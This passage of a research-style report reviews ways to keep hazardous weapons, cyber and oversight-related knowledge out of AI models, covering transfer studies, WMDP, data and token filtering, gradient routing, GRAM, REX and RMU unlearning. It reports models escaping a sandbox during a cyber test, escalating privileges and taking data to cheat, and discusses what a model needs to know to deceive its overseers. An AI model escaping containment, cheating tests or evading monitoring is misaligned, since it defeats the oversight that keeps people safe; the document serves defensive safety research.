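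*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar divide. Models got better at mathematics, coding and science by practising other subjects, but to get better at logic, simulation and work with tables they mostly had to practise those subjects directly. The paper attributes this to pretraining text containing so much mathematics, code and science that almost any reinforcement learning draws out what the model already knows. If this is right, a model could regain dangerous skill from harmless practice whenever its pretraining included the relevant material. Removing that material from pretraining would then do more good than withholding dangerous practice later. The experiments did not test this, because all the models had ordinary pretraining.

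The gains were also much smaller on harder tests in the same subjects, such as competition mathematics and difficult programming problems. The gains on easier tests may partly come from a model learning to reason longer or to present its answer correctly. A 20-point gain on a standard test therefore may not carry over to expert-level attacks.

Results vary between experiments. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics practice raised average puzzle scores from 9.07% to as much as 24.08%, which seems to conflict with the finding that puzzles need their own practice. The same practice made the models worse at coding. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that practice on games improved algebra by 21.8% and a set of cognitive tasks by 13.1%, even though the models remained poor at the games. Transfer evidently depends a lot on the model, the tasks and the starting level, so a developer would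 have to measure it in the model they intend to use.

Working habits, like subject skills, can transfer between fields. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained a model to run code while solving problems, using only mathematics problems. The model then used the tool more effectively on questions in physics, biology, business and philosophy. This is awkward for a developer building a skilled research agent, because habits such as running a test and acting on the result are just as useful in an attack.

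None of these experiments measured a dangerous skill. The nearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch placed seven months ahead of the cyber trend, though this was not a controlled experiment. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its cyber skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Coding and autonomy are among the abilities that alignment research needs most, so this account is evidence against the idea that a model trained to be a strong research engineer will be weak at cyberattacks by default.

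However, it is a second-hand report of a company's own explanation, and there was no otherwise identical model without the coding practice to compare against. Not training on security tasks is also different from removing security material from pretraining. Together with the Claudiness result, this evidence suggests that transfer depends on how similar two skills are. Anthropic's earlier models lagged in advanced mathematics despite the company's emphasis on coding agents, but that emphasis seems to have improved exploit development in a later model.

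A proper test would start with several copies of one model. Researchers would train some on research tasks, such as interpretability experiments and the engineering that alignment work shares with AI development, and leave others as controls. They would then measure every copy on new research tasks and on dangerous ones, and calculate:

spillover = gain in dangerous skill ÷ gain in research skill

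In the invented example above, the correlation between research and cyber scores is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the remainders are unrelated. An ordinary model that is one unit better at research is therefore, on average, 0.72 units better at cyberattacks. If research training raised cyber skill by only 0.2 units for each unit of research skill, it would move a model towards B's profile. Repeating the test on a model pretrained without security material would show how much of the spillover depends on knowledge a developer could have left out.

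## Choosing which weapons and cyber knowledge to remove

A developer who wants to keep knowledge out of a model has to choose what to remove before pretraining starts, and mistakes are costly to correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that curating the training text is an effective way to limit knowledge that helps with cyber and biological attacks, but that it is expensive and error-prone, and experiments give slow feedback. At least one recent developer has used much coarser filters. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam filtered out sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and left detection of individual harms to future filters.

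The developer has to draw up two collections of material. The forget set is what the model should not learn, and the retain set is what it should stay as good at as before. Three questions help to sort knowledge between them:

1. How often does alignment research use the knowledge?
2. What other abilities depend on it?
3. How much harm does it enable?

Knowledge belongs in the forget set if alignment research rarely uses it, little else depends on it, and it enables great harm. If researchers need it every day, the developer keeps it and relies on other safeguards, such as monitoring. Where these criteria conflict, the developer can divide the area into smaller parts and apply them to each part.

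Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* singles out two abilities for restriction: automating AI development work and producing catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Both could do enormous harm. Most of the engineering in alignment research is also used in AI development, but almost no alignment research involves pathogens.

A test score alone cannot show how much harm a piece of knowledge enables. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide to testing models from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a person's existing expertise and resources to a ladder, and the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible to a gate. A model can add rungs that the person is missing. The same fact may therefore matter a great deal to a trained virologist with a laboratory and hardly at all to a novice without one.

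### An early definition of hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) was an early public attempt to define hazardous knowledge. Its test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Specialists described the stages of an attack and wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer at each one. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

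Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. Green is general knowledge, such as basic cell biology. Yellow is specialist knowledge that is closely related to weapons but doesn't explain how to make one, such as expert virology. Red is knowledge that can be used directly to cause mass harm. Publishing questions about red material would help attackers, so they built the benchmark from yellow material, assuming that a model without it will also lack most of the red.

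This approach removes some legitimate scientific knowledge. For example, the biology questions cover viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. Losing this knowledge would make a model a worse medical assistant, but it would hardly affect its alignment research.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. High scores are now common. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions and between 65% and 77% on chemistry, compared with 25% for guessing on either subject. Two of the four, Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder, specialise in programming but scored 78% and 83% on biology, so building a model for one kind of work evidently does not keep hazardous knowledge out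 of it.

WMDP is still used to test unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. *ICCU* (2026) uses a version with 3,668 questions. Developers now combine WMDP with more practical tests when judging how dangerous a model is. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) adds ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. In ProtocolQA, the model must correct an error in a laboratory procedure. BioLP-bench requires long written answers about laboratory protocols, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in virology. Amazon also uses uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

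Evaluators tend to test cyber skill by having models try to break into something. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit real software flaws, and Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. In one comparison of seven models, scores on a general knowledge test ranged only from 85.5% to 90.2%, while CVE-Bench scores ranged from 26.7% to 66.7%. A developer who relied on factual questions could miss most of the difference in cyber skill.

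### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Removing weapons knowledge does the least damage to a model's other abilities. None of the five kinds of alignment research depends on it, and the abilities that do depend on it are mostly specialist, such as advanced virology. The general biology, chemistry and physics that a model might need for other work can stay in the retain set. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports no loss in unrelated abilities after filtering material on biological threats from the training text, and Anthropic reports a similar result for harmful knowledge.

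The harm is hard to estimate, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants found that access to models had no significant effect on whether people completed the laboratory work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. Removing the material would do so little damage to a model's usefulness for research that a developer does not need to resolve this uncertainty first.

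Removing nuclear knowledge offers a smaller benefit, though alignment research would lose practically nothing. A model cannot supply enriched uranium, and CSIS expects AI to help mainly states that already have scientists and a nuclear industry. Such a state could probably also obtain or train a model without the restriction.

The exception is research on safeguards and tests for these areas. Someone building a classifier to block dangerous biological requests needs realistic examples of them, and someone testing jailbreaks may need to know whether a model's answer would work, not just whether the model answered. Li and colleagues suggest giving most users the restricted model and approved users, such as virology researchers, the full one. Similarly, an alignment team could have a small group do this research with the full model and human specialists, while everyone else uses the shaped model.

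### Splitting cyber knowledge

Dangerous cyber knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge. WMDP's questions cover an attack from gathering information about a target, through finding a flaw and writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw), to what the attacker does once inside. But the questions on finding flaws also test ordinary engineering skills, such as reading source code and interpreting network data. A developer who removed everything WMDP tests would damage the abilities that research agents use most.

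Alignment researchers rarely need to build exploits or break into networks. One exception is testing whether an isolated environment, or sandbox, can contain a model. A model with this knowledge can cause substantial harm even without a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cyber test had escaped their sandbox and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models exploited an unknown flaw, gained greater privileges, moved between systems and took information that helped them cheat on the test. An assistant for interpretability or scored experiments would need none of these techniques.

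The ability to find flaws in source code belongs in the retain set, even though attackers also begin by finding a flaw. A research agent has to notice when a training program silently uses the wrong data, and a monitoring model has to notice when another model has slipped something harmful into the code. Debugging and running experiments in isolated environments also belong in the retain set because research routinely requires them, even though a model that understands sandboxes knows something about what confines it.

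There is some reason to draw the line between finding flaws and exploiting them. A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026) argues that spotting and patching a flaw is easier for language models than developing a working exploit, which often requires getting several steps right with no feedback in between. Claude Opus 5, which had no cyber tasks in its training, was also not equally good at finding and exploiting flaws. China's draft export controls make a similar distinction. They would ban exports of technology for generating malware but only restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

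Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried removing cyber material in October 2026. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that cyber content and vulnerability-research tasks had entered later stages of the company's training. Moonshot removed them from Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, and it still beat its predecessor.

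Nobody has independently verified these figures. If they are right, the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of the skill. One likely reason is that a strong programmer can work out much of what the missing material would have taught. The test combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so the score doesn't show whether Moonshot weakened the skill that matters more.

O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, thinks offensive cyber knowledge may be difficult to separate from ordinary software engineering, but notes that he once thought the same about biology. He considers trying to separate them worth studying because many proposals for containing an untrustworthy model rely on computer security, so a model that knew less about attacks would be easier to contain.

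### The dispute over deception and oversight

Knowledge of how models deceive and how people oversee them is the hardest case, because it would help a misaligned model but is also the subject of much alignment research.

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that to deceive competent overseers, a model would need to know that it is in training, how the training works, what its overseers want to see and roughly how they look for hidden aims. The author thinks a model almost certainly could not derive all this from scratch. The crude remedy is to drop the main alignment forums and a large archive of machine-learning papers from the training data, which the author guesses would remove about 80% of the relevant text.

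Such text may also affect what a model is inclined to do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on text about misaligned AI become less aligned themselves. O'Brien also worries that, unless developers filter them out, detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack will enter the training text of future models and could be useful to a misaligned one.

A model that knows nothing about alignment research would be poor at doing it, so the essay proposes pretraining without the material, checking that the model is safe, and only then fine-tuning it on alignment research under close monitoring. However, a model that behaved well before it learned how oversight works might behave differently afterwards, so the developer would have to repeat the checks on a model that now knows about them.

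Filtering may have other drawbacks. Documents that describe bad AI behaviour also contain much of what people have written about which behaviour is acceptable. A model that has never read about reward hacking may discover it during training without recognising that its developers object to it. Alignment writing may also improve a model's alignment research more than its AI development work, which is the goal of capability shaping. A sufficiently capable model could infer much of what the developer removed, though the essay's author thinks filtering would still be worthwhile.

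Experiments have settled part of the dispute. O'Brien and others at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research pretrained models on data with and without information useful for subverting oversight. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of that subject, but they kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This result is encouraging for building agents that run scored experiments, but an auditor needs some of the knowledge that the filter removes.

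The case for filtering to improve a model's inclinations is weaker. O'Brien recalls that when the *Alignment Pretraining* team removed almost all discussion of AI from the training text of a model with seven billion weights, alignment improved only modestly on a simple test. Adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI helped far more, so the team did not make filtering a central recommendation.

A developer can reduce the conflict by splitting this area too. Models that do auditing and conceptual work would keep access to published research on deception, including the general idea of reward hacking. The developer would keep its exact tests and monitoring arrangements out of the training text of every model, including the research assistants. The essay proposes a similar category of information too sensitive even for a trusted assistant. Models that only run scored experiments could work with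 less of the literature, depending on the failure they are working on.

### Misuse and misaligned models

Bengio and colleagues list malicious use of AI separately from malfunctions, which include loss of control. Removing knowledge from a model may reduce one of these risks but do little about the other. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Knowledge | Use in alignment research | What else depends on it | Harm it enables | Threat that removal mainly reduces | Choice |
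|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Only safeguards and tests for this area | Advanced virology | Very high | Misuse by people | Remove |
| Chemical weapons | Only safeguards and tests for this area | Some specialist chemistry | High | Misuse by people | Remove |
| Nuclear weapons | Only safeguards and tests for this area | Some nuclear engineering | Very high, but mainly through states | Misuse by states | Remove |
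| Building exploits and breaking into networks | Rare, apart from testing sandboxes | Professional security testing | High | Both | Remove |
| Finding flaws in source code | Common | Code review and monitoring | Medium | Both | Keep |
| Isolated experiments and debugging | Constant | Nearly all software engineering | Low to medium | A misaligned model | Keep |
| Published research on deception and oversight | High in auditing and conceptual work | Recognising bad behaviour | Uncertain | A misaligned model | Keep for those two kinds of work |
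| Exact tests and monitoring in use | Only for those who design them | Very little | High if the model is misaligned | A misaligned model | Remove |

What to remove first depends on who can use the model. If a developer sells access to the public, it should remove biological weapons knowledge first. If only the developer's own staff use the model for alignment research, misuse is less likely, although someone could still steal the weights. Removing knowledge of network intrusion and of the developer's own monitoring then matters more, because the model itself may be the adversary. A misaligned model could carry out a cyberattack directly, but it would need people or automated laboratories to make a biological weapon.

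Removal gives limited protection if the model can get the material back. O'Brien warns that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune them on the missing subject or put the relevant documents in a prompt. A research agent with a web browser could look up the documents itself, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in context. The developer therefore has to control what the agent can read as well as what it learned. Restricting web access may not hurt the agent's research much, since Chen and colleagues' agents seemed to need their literature survey more than internet access. A fixed library of screened papers could provide the survey without web access.

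## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during pretraining

Once a developer has drawn up a forget set, it has to find that material among hundreds of millions of documents and keep the model from learning it. The simplest way is to delete whole documents. Some newer methods delete only individual words. Others train the model on everything but confine what it learns from hazardous text to a part of the network that the developer can remove.

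### Filtering whole documents

To filter documents, a developer labels each document in a sample as hazardous or harmless and trains a classifier on the sample. The classifier then scores every document in the collection, and the developer deletes those that score above a chosen threshold.

Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, but usually lowers precision, the share of deleted documents that are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a biology classifier with 98% recall and 44% precision. If a million documents included 10,000 hazardous ones, this classifier would catch 9,800 and miss 200, but it would also delete about 12,500 harmless documents. Many of these would probably come from neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary biology, because they look most like the hazardous documents.

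That classifier comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reduced the computation needed by starting with a word search. A language model listed about 6,000 terms typical of writing on biological threats. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms, so they went straight into the training set. A small classifier then reviewed the rest, using about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

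The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). For the strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word search flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. The team repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as much as the unfiltered one.

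Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, far better than random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering had only minor effects on general ability. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject.

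O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also tried training the filtered models on false information. They had a language model write misleading versions of biology papers and added them to the final stage of training. This often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Anthropic ran a similar study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six classifiers. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions. It scored 0.96 on F1, which combines precision and recall, but was too expensive to run on the whole collection. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.94.

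Adding the large model as a second step made the filter worse, and hazardous knowledge even rose slightly. The team had tested its classifiers on documents written by a language model, which may differ from real pretraining text. So a developer can't choose a filter by its classifier score alone, and has to train a model on the filtered text to see whether the filter worked.

Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly, but stricter thresholds began to harm performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and do not say how much of the text they removed. Because the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing,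 the study is weak evidence about models that know the subject well. *Deep Ignorance* is more informative because its unfiltered model scored 50% on the biology questions.

### Filtering single tokens

Useful documents often contain a little hazardous material. A news story about water supply may include two sentences on a disease, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole story. Models can learn from even short passages. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

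Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted the tokens instead. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while retaining the nearby subject of biology.

Labelling every token by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features in an existing model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it covered a phrase such as "insert the catheter" as well as the word "catheter". Running the autoencoder on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so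 they used its labels to train a smaller classifier. The classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or to computers.

A model's error in predicting tokens is called its loss. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens:

- With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its errors in predicting them.
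- With removal, training also ignores those errors, but a placeholder replaces each medical token so that the model never reads it.

Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medical words because they remain in its input. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At 521 million weights, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions after either kind of filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but did not affect other subjects. Their written answers were also poor, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

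Some researchers have worried that a model ignorant of a subject would be harder to control on that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others normally. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. However, filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different parts of a subject removed from the training data.

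### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering caused one of about 30-fold. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

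Compute can be roughly converted into model size, because developers who train models as efficiently as possible increase the number of weights and the amount of text by about the same factor. Compute therefore grows with the square of model size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so on medical text the token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good as an ordinary model with about 21 million weights, or 1/84 as many. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, so the document-filtered model was comparable to an ordinary one with about 330 million.

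A model with 21 million weights would be about a third of the size of the smallest one that Rathi and Radford trained. The 7,000-fold figure therefore seems to depend on extrapolating the trend below that size, and is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The slowdown can also be expressed as a delay, which is what capability shaping aims for. If a developer uses ten times as much compute for each new generation of models and the slowdown stays constant, a 7,000-fold slowdown would delay the models' ability in the removed subject by nearly four generations, and a 30-fold slowdown by about one and a half. An attacker would not need 7,000 times as much compute to restore the knowledge, because retraining a finished model on one subject takes much less compute than pretraining. The slowdown is also measured on text prediction, and a model that predicts medical articles badly might still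 manage some medical tasks.

The slowdown depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold and delete more text, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But the extra filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything.

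### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, handles labelling errors differently. It makes chosen material change only designated parts of a network, and the developer later deletes those parts.

In ordinary training, every weight follows the same rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight increased slightly. Selective gradient masking, the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, divides the weights into a small forget group and a large retain group, and the training text into hazardous, harmless and unlabelled material. When the model trains on hazardous text, the method sets the gradient of every retain weight to zero, so those weights don't change.

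| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Forget group only |
| Labelled harmless | Retain group only | Retain group only |
| Unlabelled | All | Both groups |

Training on harmless text with the forget weights switched off teaches the model to work without them. After pretraining, the developer sets all the forget weights to zero.

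The method tolerates unlabelled hazardous documents because the two groups of weights specialise. Once labelled examples have made the forget group good at a hazardous subject, the model relies on that group whenever the subject appears. An unlabelled document on that subject then mostly changes the forget weights, even though nothing stops it from changing the retain weights. Shilov and colleagues checked this by switching off the masking and measuring the gradients. Text from the forget set produced much larger relative changes in the forget group than in the retain group.

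They measured the remaining leakage by training models on English and Spanish children's stories and then removing their knowledge of Spanish. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, less than 1% of the missed text had leaked into the retained weights, whereas all of it would have leaked with a filter. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

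In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The forget group contained only one of 32 attention heads (parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter that deleted only biology articles and a strict one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking removed more biology than either filter, and the masked model's loss on the related subjects was between those of the two filtered models. The masked model seems to have kept some chemistry and medicine from articles that the strict filter deleted, while learning less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did.

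The method slowed learning. Shilov and colleagues put the slowdown at 5% of training compute in one place and 6% in another. An ordinary filter would be better if the labels were perfect, but nobody has perfect labels for a real pretraining collection.

### One training run, several capability profiles

An alignment team may need models with more than one capability profile. Testing sandboxes requires knowing how to build exploits, while running scored experiments does not. With data filtering, each profile requires a separate pretraining run.

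*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get several capability profiles from one pretraining run. The method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, it uses the main network and the virology modules. This training always updates the modules but only sometimes updates the main network. Updating the main network more often makes the full model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the model after the developer removes the modules.

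The main test of GRAM used a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM kept and removed these subjects about as well as separate models trained on filtered data, and performed nearly as well as an ordinary model on general text. When some of the hazardous text had no label, GRAM removed far more of the hazardous knowledge than filtering did. It supported five profiles with one training run instead of five.

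Roland and colleagues also trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. The larger models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on the rest, which is good evidence that the approach still works after some increase in scale. The cybersecurity result needs more caution because the cybersecurity text was academic papers, and a model that is bad at predicting those can still be able to break into a computer using what it knows about programming.

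### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All of these methods require pretraining a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to apply gradient masking to a model that has already learned the hazardous material. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. One of the models tested, Qwen3.5, has 35 billion weights and uses eight of the 256 experts in each layer for each token.

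The method, called REX, works as follows:

1. It finds the experts that hazardous text uses much more often than general text does. It copies eight of them in each layer and weakens the originals.
2. It continues training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones, with the new experts switched off. Both kinds of text train the router, which learns to send hazardous material to the new experts.
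3. It deletes the new experts and then uses a conventional unlearning method to suppress what remains.

The effect of deleting experts depends on which ones are deleted. In one model, removing the new experts lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, but removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. Even so, the rest of the network retained a good deal of biology knowledge, as the results for Qwen3.5 show.

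| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no unlearning | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Unlearning only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, after more training with the new experts put back and then deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| The same, after more training without the new experts | 63.0% | 79.4% |

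Jin, Ma and colleagues emphasise that deleting the experts changes MMLU by less than three points, but that figure compares the finished model with and without its new experts. With the experts deleted, the model scores 5.2 points below the original Qwen3.5. Unlearning alone initially achieves most of the reduction in hazardous knowledge and lowers MMLU by only 0.6 points. REX's advantage appears after further training, when the hazardous-knowledge score of the model treated with unlearning alone climbs back to 78.8%.

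The last two rows show that REX helps a developer with a finished model more than it protects against someone who steals the weights. Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it, and they can leave the new experts in place to absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues trained the model without them, accuracy on hazardous biology rose to 63.0%, even though they had removed life-science material from the training text.

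Most of the general knowledge that the models lost was closely related to the hazardous knowledge being removed, so an alignment researcher would hardly notice the loss. In the biology tests, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop. For Intern-S2, one of the other models, accuracy on those subjects was 68.2% with the full method and 85.8% with unlearning alone, while accuracy on everything else differed by only one point.

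Removing cyber knowledge appeared to harm general ability less. Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.7 points. But the study's general tests did not include programming, the closest useful skill. Removing cyber knowledge also lowered Gemma 4's score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, though further training raised it to 69.9%. A developer building a research agent would need to test coding before relying on this method.

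### Comparing the methods

| Method | Robustness | Cost to nearby subjects | Cost in compute | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Withstood 10,000 steps of retraining | Minor in *Deep Ignorance*, higher with strict thresholds | Under 1% of training | 6.9 billion weights |
| Token filtering | Removal needed 13 times as much retraining text as unlearning did | Slight loss in biology | Small share of training | 1.8 billion |
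| Selective gradient masking | Needed 7 times as much retraining text as unlearning did | Between those of a weak and a strict filter | 5% to 6% | 254 million |
| Removable modules (GRAM) | About as good as filtering after brief retraining | Small on retained material | One run instead of five for five profiles | 5 billion |
| Removable experts (REX) | Good if the experts stay in place during later training, otherwise partial | Clear loss in biology and health | Extra training, but no new pretraining | 35 billion |

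These robustness results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For keeping weapons knowledge out of a new model, document filtering has the strongest support because *Deep Ignorance* tested it on a fairly large model and it took little extra compute. Token filtering looks better where hazardous and useful material appear on the same page. Gradient masking is worth its extra compute mainly when the developer expects many labelling errors or wants to keep a full version of the model for approved users.

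### Larger models and harder subjects

The largest model pretrained in any of these experiments, apart from Anthropic's model of undisclosed size, had 6.9 billion weights. Rathi and Radford and Roland and colleagues both found that the effect of removal grew with scale, which suggests the methods could work better on leading models. But they could also work worse, because larger models learn more from each example and so may acquire a skill from the few documents that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of hazardous documents, a filter has to become more accurate as the training collection expands.

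O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to keep working as models improve. The scaling results don't test this, because they measure how well models predict text about a subject filtered out of their training data, not whether a stronger model could infer the missing facts. None of the small models in these experiments could have inferred them, so testing this would require much stronger models.

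The stand-in subjects may also make the methods look more effective than they would be on hazardous material. Spanish, medicine and biology have distinctive vocabularies that help a classifier find them, whereas text about exploit development largely uses the language of ordinary programming. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text about a subject, so it may miss text that improves the same ability without mentioning that subject. A tutorial on managing computer memory, for example, might help a model write exploits. Moonshot's limited success with its Kimi model is consistent with this concern, though the company removed cyber material from later training rather than from pretraining.

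*Deep Ignorance* offers a reason why filtering works on some targets and not others. In earlier experiments, models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory method, because a model can learn it only from a small set of documents. A general tendency, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, requires no particular facts, and a model can pick it up from almost any text.

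This is a hypothesis drawn from comparing separate studies, but developers can use it to sort the forget set. Filtering should work well on precise knowledge, such as methods for making a pathogen more dangerous or the exact tests and monitoring that a company uses on its own models. Persistence and a willingness to deceive are tendencies, and a developer who wants to reduce them will have to change how the model is trained after pretraining.

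## Removing knowledge after training, and testing whether it is gone

A developer may discover only after pretraining that a model has learned dangerous information, or may start from a model that someone else trained on unfiltered text. Repeating pretraining with filtering or gradient routing would be expensive, so the usual alternative is unlearning, which adjusts the trained model using a small amount of text. But unlearning often keeps the knowledge from appearing in the model's outputs without removing it from the model.

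### How representation misdirection works

As text passes through a network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 alongside WMDP, scrambles these activations when the text is hazardous:

1. The developer assembles a forget set and a retain set. Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as forget sets, and Wikipedia articles as the retain set.
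2. The developer keeps an untouched copy of the model, chooses one layer, and picks a random direction that stays the same throughout.
3. On forget text, training pushes the chosen layer's activations towards a distant point in that direction. On retain text, training keeps them close to the activations of the untouched copy.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as a sum of two parts:

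loss = average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the chosen layer's activations for a text x, and h₀(x) is the same for the untouched copy. The target lies along a random direction u, at a distance set by c. The notation ‖·‖² means squared distance. A higher α better preserves the model's other abilities but removes less of the targeted knowledge.

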